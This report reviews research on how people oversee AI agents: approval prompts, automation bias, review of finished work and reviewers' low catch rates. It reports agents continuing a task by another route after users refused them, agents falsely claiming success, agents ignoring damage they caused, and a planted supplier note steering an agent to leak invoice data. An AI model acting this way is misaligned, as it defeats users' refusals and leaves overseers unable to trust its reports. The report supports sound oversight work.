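Most of these studies compare people who have an automated aid with people who don't, so they can't show whether people defer more to a machine than to a colleague who made the same mistake. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 working teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, already scored 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI system had. The score was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher one of the four combinations of scorer and version. A list beside the work marked each answer as correct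 or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade with simple arithmetic. They entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade.

| Version | Gap when a colleague gave the 5 | Gap when an AI gave the 5 | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair grade 8) | About 1.4 points | About 1.6 points | 0.30 points larger with AI |
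| Lenient (fair grade 2) | About 1.9 points | About 1.8 points | Not statistically significant |

The main finding is that the gap in the harsh version was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference is 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The estimate for the lenient version is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

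The size of these gaps may matter more than the difference between them to someone deciding how far to rely on reviewers. The original score was wrong by three points. After teachers reviewed it with the answers already marked, their average grade was still about 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair one, whoever had supposedly given the score. Some of this could be legitimate disagreement, because teachers may consider things other than the number of correct answers. The results held up when the researchers moved the fair grade by a point. However, we can't tell from these averages how many teachers caught the error, because the same average could come from many teachers making small corrections or from some fixing the grade completely and others leaving it alone.

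In the harsh version, the AI effect was clear only among teachers who were younger than 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated themselves as good with technology. Monash University's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou calling this "counterintuitive and concerning," since the people who promote AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. This pattern is a reason to doubt that comfort with technology makes someone a good reviewer. But the differences between groups are less certain than the overall effect, because some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for the two age groups.

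The explanation for the effect is also less certain. The researchers suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence, and calculate that the AI's perceived ability could account for about 73% of the effect. But they asked about ability only after the teachers had graded, so the teachers may have been justifying what they had just done. The paper also reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred because the AI seemed more able. Like the students in the flight simulator, the teachers gave weight to a system they did not particularly trust. Their average agreement that AI can grade fairly was 0.03 on a scale from −5 to +5.

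In some ways, the experiment probably overstates how well reviewers perform. Each teacher checked one grade, with the evidence in view and without first seeing a long run of correct grades that could dull their attention. But the experiment also lacked things that might have helped them, such as real consequences for a student.

### What carries over to agents

An agent acts for itself, whereas a decision aid only advises a person, but both kinds of error can still occur. When auto mode's classifier lets an action through, the user may assume that nothing is wrong, like a student whose aid gave no warning.

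People who review agents are probably more likely to trust them too much than too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias mostly involve diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Algorithm aversion appears mainly in forecasting, where any method will sometimes be wrong. Checking whether a command would delete a colleague's branch is diagnosis. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, automation bias also tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis. An approval prompt proposes a specific action.

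Three things seem to decide whether second-guessing an automated system helps: independent information, time, and knowledge of what the system cannot see.

Independent information is the hardest to carry over to agent review. The simulator had gauges that were always right, and the call workers had the caller's account. Someone reviewing an agent often has only the agent's description of its work, so the organization has to supply another source, such as the server's list of branches. The teachers showed that having the information in view may not be enough. The call workers may have done better because they heard the caller themselves and could form an opinion that didn't start from the score. Before looking at the agent's list, a reviewer could similarly write down which branches should be deleted, although none of these experiments tested that.

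The call workers made their decision before anything happened to the family. A reviewer of an AI agent is in the same position only if the agent has to ask before it acts. Otherwise the reviewer checks the work after any harm is done, and having more time helps only if the work can be undone. If the agent does wait, requiring reviewers to take time before answering may help, since Caruso and colleagues cite evidence that forcing searchers to delay their answers can reduce the effect of rare targets. Too little time also changes who is at fault. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made under an unreasonable workload shouldn't count as automation bias, and an employer who gives one person hundreds of approvals an hour can hardly blame the errors on that person's psychology.

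People's knowledge of information the system lacks carries over best to checking agents. The user knows what they meant by "clean up old branches", just as the Greek teachers knew about illness and family trouble that no grading system would take into account. But users often can't tell what information an agent has. Allegheny's score used administrative records, so a worker could tell that the caller's story wasn't in it, whereas an agent may have read the project's files, a web page and last month's messages, or none of them. People who used to do the work themselves have some advantage. A programmer who has cleared out old branches by hand has probably had to ask a colleague whether one was still in use, and knows that the answer wasn't written down anywhere the agent could have looked.

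## Approving agent actions before they run

Most vendors ask people to catch an agent's mistakes at an approval prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 used such prompts. Unlike later checks, a prompt appears before the action runs, so refusing prevents the harm entirely. But the person has to judge the action from a short description.

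### What the prompt shows

A typical approval prompt shows the command the agent wants to run and offers a few replies, often including "yes, and don't ask again." *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word, and searched the file for the old and new words. The command was harmless, but the user would have had to read shell code to know that. One of the replies would also have stopped Codex from asking again about the editing command, which can change other files too.

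Even people who read shell code can miss what a command will do. In the shell, a tilde (~) stands for the user's home directory, where most personal files are. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but didn't mark the character as a literal name, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

Other commands run instructions stored elsewhere. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of "make clean," which programmers run to clear old build files. The command looks up what to delete in a separate file, the Makefile. In one of the paper's two example projects, the Makefile deletes only the build folder, but in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. A prompt that shows only the command would look the same in both.

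Sometimes an action is dangerous because of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so to see a reason to refuse, the user has to remember the restriction and know what went into the file.

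### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published the largest test so far of how well people catch dangerous commands at permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but didn't know what behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

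| Who or what checked the command | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|
| All testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts | About 5% |
| Auto mode's classifier, on the same commands | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. In Anthropic's earlier tests on 10,000 real actions, it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones, so its high score doesn't come from blocking everything.

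With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain how well the result carries over to ordinary work. The testers were in a disposable test environment and weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose and might have approved commands they would refuse on their own machines. They also lacked a human reviewer's main advantage, which is knowing the project and who else depends on it.

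Other features of the experiment probably made the task easier than real work. The testers knew they were being watched, and the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, whereas a real agent's overreach often looks like a sensible next step. The classifier also missed 17% of cases of real overreach in Anthropic's earlier test, compared with 11% of cases here.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so we can't tell from the averages whether one tester in seven was careful and would have caught nearly everything, or everyone was careful about one time in seven. An employer would want to know, because in the first case it could find the careful people and give them the job. The fall from 17% to 5% also comes from comparing different testers, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

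Declining attention is still a plausible explanation. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code changes. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% as they gained experience, and their requests for changes halved. Better code could explain some of this shift.

Anthropic also had a reason to want a low human score, since it published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. A repeat of the test by someone without a product to sell would be useful.

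People did much better in two other experiments from 2026. In one by Hossain and colleagues, 20 volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests. In the other, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry reviewed every action in an agent's simulated day and blocked about 60% of the overreach. But half of the requests in the first experiment were malicious, and seven of the 18 actions in the second were overreach. Harmful actions are much rarer at work, and people tend to miss rare targets. Participants also had nothing to do except review. For a programmer who answers dozens of prompts a day while doing something else, 13.6% is therefore the safer figure to plan around until the employer has measured its own staff.

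### Harm in real sessions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier article. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one prompt in a hundred deserved a refusal. To judge the reviewers, we need to know how much harm gets past them.

Anthropic tried to measure this with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The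 gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the tester experiment, this comparison comes from real work, but users chose their own mode because auto mode was still optional. Anthropic advised against using auto mode as a substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have done their most dangerous work under manual approval, which would raise the harm rate for manual approval even if they reviewed well. Users who switched to auto mode early may also have been more skilled.

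The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag different kinds of sessions in the two modes, the rates could differ for that reason alone. In a "manually approved" session, a person may not have seen every command, because many users have set rules that let whole classes of command run without a prompt. The comparison is decent evidence that manual mode, as people use it, doesn't prevent more harm than auto mode, but it doesn't show how well a careful reviewer would do.

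### Why people reject plans more often than actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before it starts work, but only 3% of single actions. One likely reason is that plans are easier to judge, since users can compare them with what they wanted without decoding a command. Users also see far fewer plans than requests to approve single actions.

People also lose little by rejecting a plan, because the agent hasn't done any work yet and will usually offer a revised version. The 39% suggests that people are willing to say no when asked about something they know, though it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

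Organizations should therefore ask people to judge purpose, scope and ownership early. If a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches," a good plan would list the branches and show that they are on the shared server. The user could then object before the agent wrote any commands. A plan that just read "remove stale branches" would add nothing to the original request.

People can approve plans without reading them carefully or fully understanding them. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or skipped past them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes." The researchers also cite another company's system in which engineers approved 82% of plans, so the 39% rejection rate won't hold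 everywhere.

A polished plan can also rest on a false assumption. One interviewee described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some out of the code. Approving a plan therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The agent should have to ask again before taking any destructive step that the plan didn't mention.

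Felder and colleagues built a tool that labels a plan's assumptions with the evidence for them and lets reviewers comment on each part. In a trial with 16 developers, reviewers using the tool focused more of their comments on what the software should do and how to verify it. They also took longer, so this kind of review is best suited to larger or riskier tasks.

### What practitioners say they check

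Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and the tester experiment is a reason to doubt the most flattering ones. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that developers who review code carefully still often approve actions without a close look.

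About 77% of respondents look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. These habits are sensible, but they depend on the prompt looking risky or surprising, which a request to run "make clean" does not.

Almost all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. Reading changes nothing, but an agent that reads a password can pass it on. Many respondents (62%) said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but it is difficult to notice when a routine command will reach that data.

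Several interviewees said they considered whether they could undo an action. One relied on backups and preferred to carry out deletions personally. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be reversed and how. Deleting a file is only an inconvenience if there is a backup, but an agent's request to delete it looks the same whether or not one exists.

An agent may continue a task another way after a user refuses its request. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and proceeded by a different method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that method respected the refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may mean that it shouldn't use the password at all, but the software may record only that it can't open that file. Until products can record which of these the user meant, reviewers should state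 the reason for an important refusal and check what the agent does next.

### Rules that users write themselves

Letting people decide in advance can reduce the number of prompts. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were part of the assigned task, and the other seven were overreach. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

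The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of overreach, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action and 54% in the group with the AI filter. The difference between the rule writers and the group that judged every action is statistically significant, but the difference between the rule writers and the filter group isn't after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The main problem was that most rules left the decision to an approval prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually approved the action when prompted. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

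| Action nobody had asked for | Approved by people who judged every action | Approved by rule writers who had chosen "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |

The experiment doesn't show why rule writers approved more. They saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask," so the two columns compare slightly different groups of people. Writing rules might also have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Some may have liked the agent's ideas, since calling the airport would do little harm and nothing in the simulation was real. But in 56 cases, participants saw a prompt for an action that they had said, before the simulation, the agent should never take. They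 approved it in 24 of them.

The middle choice, "ask," protects people only if they refuse when the agent requests permission. "Never" is the better choice for anyone who already knows that an agent shouldn't read private messages. The rule writers didn't notice the difference in protection, since participants in all three groups reported high control.

### When agents damage files

To study what happens when these arrangements fail, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect yet.

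Failures of human review contributed to the damage in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports fit both descriptions. More reports involved failures of the AI model (168) or of the harness, the software that carries out the model's actions and applies the guardrails (218), so inattentive users are not to blame for most of this damage.

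The reports also show that approval before an action matters because the damage is often hard to undo. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. Agents were little help in noticing trouble, since in 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

These figures are not rates for ordinary use. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, which probably makes permanent loss look more common than it is. Public reports also leave out harm that nobody noticed.

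### Choosing what to ask people

The simplest remedy is to cut the number of prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer, because routine prompts use up attention needed for dangerous ones. Choosing which prompts to keep is difficult, because reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) models reviewers who become more likely to approve with each prompt, and concludes that fewer prompts help only if the ones that matter remain. Even keeping those may not be enough. Yan's AI filter cut the prompts from 18 to ten and kept every case of overreach, but people still approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% when they judged all 18 actions. The session may have been too short for fatigue to matter much.

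Better prompts seem more promising. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each use one of four prompt designs to judge six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
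| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. The final step, organizing the facts into a statement of the consequence, may have helped further, but with 20 people per design the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best design, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe. That design also took about 17 seconds longer per prompt than the basic one, which would add nearly half an hour to a day with 100 prompts, so it is practical only for a minority of actions.

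In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu and colleagues describe a system that tests a command's effects before approval. It runs each command in an isolated container with no network access and records file changes and attempted connections. An AI approver then decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files, and on 102 harmless versions with the same commands. An approver that saw only the conversation and the command let harm through in 18% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 62% of the harmless ones. When it also saw the effects, those figures fell to 8% and 1%. The study didn't test human approvers, but a person looking at the same command wouldn't see its effects either.

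Another option, used in a system built by Zhong and colleagues, is to hold an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user can then review one set of changes instead of answering a prompt for each command. This works for edits and deletions, but reading a secret can't be undone, so the system still asks before the agent opens sensitive files.

For routine commands, the evidence favors an automated check over a person clicking through prompts, but the automated check also needs the right information. When Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on their 102 dangerous tasks, using a classifier model from OpenAI instead of Anthropic's own, 63% still ended in harm, compared with 72% when nothing checked the commands. Auto mode evaluates the command and the user's messages, so it can miss damage hidden inside a tool, just as a person can.

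People are more useful for reviewing the few actions that could do serious or permanent harm, and Anthropic still recommends that users review changes themselves in those cases. These approval prompts should go to someone who knows the system, and they should show what the action would do and how to recover if it goes wrong. Before an agent deletes remote branches, for example, the prompt could list each branch, who last worked on it and whether another copy exists. It could go to the person who looks after the server as well as the programmer who asked for the cleanup.

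## Checking an agent's finished work

People who let an agent run without approval prompts have another chance to catch its mistakes when they review the result. They can take their time because no command is awaiting approval, but they haven't seen the steps that produced the result. If an agent reports that it has removed 14 old branches, for example, the list of remaining branches doesn't show whether a colleague still needed one of the removed branches.

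A record of an agent's steps usually exists, but people seldom read it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent work and relied mostly on reviewing its output. Reviewing was slow because they hadn't written the code and didn't know it well. They also had to review the code again each time the agent fixed something, because it might have changed other parts too.

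The developers coped by taking shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and judging that the code "looked legit."

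*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 programmers who use AI. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. About 73% ran the code and checked the output, and 27% used unit tests, which are small automated checks of one part of a program. All but one had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and the survey couldn't count bugs that nobody had found yet.

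### The experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch such bugs. They gave each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in the other two, with a comment explaining the problem.

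Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing in a task, they had to run and pass a set of automatic checks. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. Code with silent defects still passed, so participants had to find the defects some other way.

They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. That figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose:

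| What the code had to do | Silent defect | Test that exposes it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged back-to-back classes | One class ends exactly when the next begins | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Counted each member in only one class | One member attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | One machine has two readings, the older listed first | 4 of 12 |
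| Put waitlist requests in order | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | A member's earlier request appears later in the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separated tags that differed only in capital letters | The list contains both "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | A member has a charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

Some features of the experiment made defects easier to catch than they would be at work. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, the code was short, and a written brief listed every requirement. On the other hand, mistakes had no bad consequences, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because of this.

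### How a check can miss the fault

The billing task, the last in the table, shows how someone can check the work repeatedly and learn nothing. The code had to total each member's charges by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds too.

Suppose a reviewer tests the code on a member with one approved charge of $50, and it correctly returns $50. The reviewer then adds a cancelled charge of $20, a sensible test because the brief mentions cancellations, and the code again correctly returns $50. The fault shows up only in tests that include a refund. With a $50 charge and a $50 refund, the total should be zero, but the code still returns $50. Any number of tests without a refund would have passed, each giving the reviewer more reason to trust the code. Reading the code could also reveal the fault, if the reviewer was looking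 for how it handled refunds.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each of the 71 silent defects. Their counts show where the 43 unsuccessful reviews went wrong:

| Where the review failed | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
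| Recognized the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

A general check meant something like rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In the 34 reviews in the first three rows, the participant never produced evidence of the fault. These participants needed a different test, because the output they had was correct and telling them to look at it more carefully would have done little good.

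### The gap between confidence and detection

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 reviews (79%) that missed or failed to fix a silent defect. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. A manager who asks reviewers whether they are sure the solution works will therefore get similar answers whether or not they fixed the defect.

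Participants saw their results after the first round. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence barely changed. They went beyond the required checks about as often in both rounds (about 92% of reviews in the first and 91% in the second), but they interpreted what they found better, and their tests also seem to have been better targeted. Some may just have learned to expect traps. One said that unexpectedly failing a task had suggested there might be a trap. People reviewing real work seldom find out so quickly how they did.

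Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Asking reviewers whether they checked more or less carefully than usual may therefore be more informative than asking if they are sure.

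Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. Part of the difference must be repair time, since people who found a defect then had to fix it. But successful reviewers also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%), as we would expect if they were reading and thinking. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

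*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a narrower task. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. In the study, 86 Python programmers judged whether AI-written assertions were correct. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. They took 123 seconds on average to recognize a faulty assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake.

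Plain-English explanations didn't help the programmers. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion did, they were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with none. In a follow-up with ten people who thought aloud, those who judged that an assertion was wrong had usually worked through a specific example that would break it. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in seven of 12 cases.

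### After a visible failure

Seeing an agent fail may not make people check its later work more carefully. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came before or after the silent defect. But how recently they had seen a failure seemed to matter. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

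These groups are very small, with the 24 results coming from 12 people and the 11 from six. If the six had fixed two more defects, their rate would have been 27%. The difference is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.046), though it held up when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They call the result suggestive, and it fits older evidence that people monitor automation less when it has been reliable. The first figure matters as much for planning as the second, because even people who had just watched the agent fail missed or failed to fix half of the defects in the next task.

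### Better views of the agent's steps

If hidden steps are part of the problem, showing them more clearly might solve it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its actions as it works, with summaries and screenshots.

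The first study used this standard view. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six of the ten, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. Several participants also found the record long and repetitive.

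In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three shorter summaries. The flowchart showed the main steps in order. The citation view was a short text with links to the evidence. The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that nobody in the family would bring a guest.

| Summary | Wrong answers spotted | Correct answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
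|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The researchers tested each summary on different questions, only two of which had wrong answers, so the differences in results may come from the questions. Participants' written explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price in one of them, and a flowchart of the steps will look fine.

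The third study combined the best features in a new interface, which linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with it and four with the standard view. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, only two more correct judgments out of 48. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident than with the standard view, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64. The size of that increase is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

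The green check marks may have contributed. The interface put one beside each requirement that the agent's record showed as met, even if the record was wrong. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the interface's benefit. A better view can evidently help reviewers find the right place to look faster, but it can't correct errors in the record it summarizes.

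Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. Objections became rarer over the study period, but false reports made up a growing share of them. The count excludes false reports that developers believed.

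### Handing the check to an AI

Many reviewers ask an AI to do the checking, often the same agent that did the work. How well this works depends on what the AI has been told. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small set of experiments with bugs planted in short functions. Claude found all five textbook errors every time. When bugs took knowledge of a particular field to spot, AI reviewers without a written specification found anywhere from none to all of them. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised a different issue and declared the code correct.

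AI-written tests also tend to catch fewer faults when the model has already seen the faulty code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five AI models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code. The models probably took the code as a guide to what the program should do, and so wrote tests that agreed with its mistakes. The researchers picked faults that were hard to detect and used mostly small models, so the gap is more useful than the rates themselves.

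*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) compared AI-written and human-written tests by four methods and found the AI-written ones no weaker. A reviewer who wants an AI's help should therefore start a new conversation, give the AI the original request without the finished code, and ask for tests. The reviewer still has to read the tests to see what they leave out.

### A review procedure

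People may also do better when they decide on the right answer before they see the work. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a trial of a tool called TiCoder with 15 Python programmers. Before seeing any code, the programmers looked at example inputs and either judged whether a proposed output was right or said what the output should be. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), participants judged AI-generated code correctly about twice as often with the tool as without it. Some of that gain probably came from the tool using their answers to discard some of the faulty code.

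Together with the failures in the silent defect experiment, this suggests the following procedure:

1. Before opening the work, reread the request and write down at least one result that would prove the work wrong. For the billing task, it could be "a member with a charge and an equal refund still owes money." The defects in the experiment suggest where to look: exact boundaries, duplicates, items out of order, and entries that should cancel out.
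2. Work out the right answer by hand and write that down too.
3. Run the test on the work itself. The agent's summary, its plan and its own tests don't count.
4. Compare the result with the written answer. Five reviews in the experiment produced evidence of the defect and misread it, and a written answer should make that harder to do.
5. If the agent changes anything in response, run every test again.

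Some tests need preparation before the agent starts. For example, if an agent is asked to "clean up old branches," its work is wrong if it deleted a branch that somebody still needed. To check for this, the reviewer needs a list of the branches that existed before the cleanup, with the name of whoever last worked on each.

Step 1 also shows whether the reviewer is the right person. The developer who released a feature in Go could read every line but might have struggled to say what a mistake would look like. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more Python skill fixed more silent defects, while people with more experience using agents did not. A reviewer who can't think of a result that would prove the work wrong should pass the review to someone who can.

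An organization has to set aside time for the procedure in advance. In the experiment, which used short functions, successful reviews took about five minutes longer than unsuccessful ones, including time spent on repairs. For someone who does 20 such reviews a day, that would add an hour and 40 minutes. Few people have that much time to spare, so the full procedure is best kept for work where an unnoticed fault would be expensive or hard to reverse. Other work can get a quick look, provided the reviewer records that the check was limited. If a full review runs out of time, the reviewer should record which tests they didn't run, so that nobody later mistakes the approval for a complete check.

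## Training staff to question AI

When staff miss an agent's mistakes, companies usually train them, and the EU AI Act requires companies to support AI literacy. Training can teach people how AI goes wrong, build their skill in the work they are checking, or let them practice catching errors. These kinds of training may have quite different effects on the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions or faults that people detect and stop.

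Suppose an agent asked to "clean up old branches" shows a programmer a list of branches it proposes to delete. A programmer with AI literacy knows that agents sometimes do more than anyone asked. A programmer skilled in the work knows that names beginning with "origin/" usually refer to copies on the shared server. A programmer with practice has already judged several such lists, some harmful and some harmless, and found out afterwards which ones they got wrong.

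### What people still miss after a course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what AI models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

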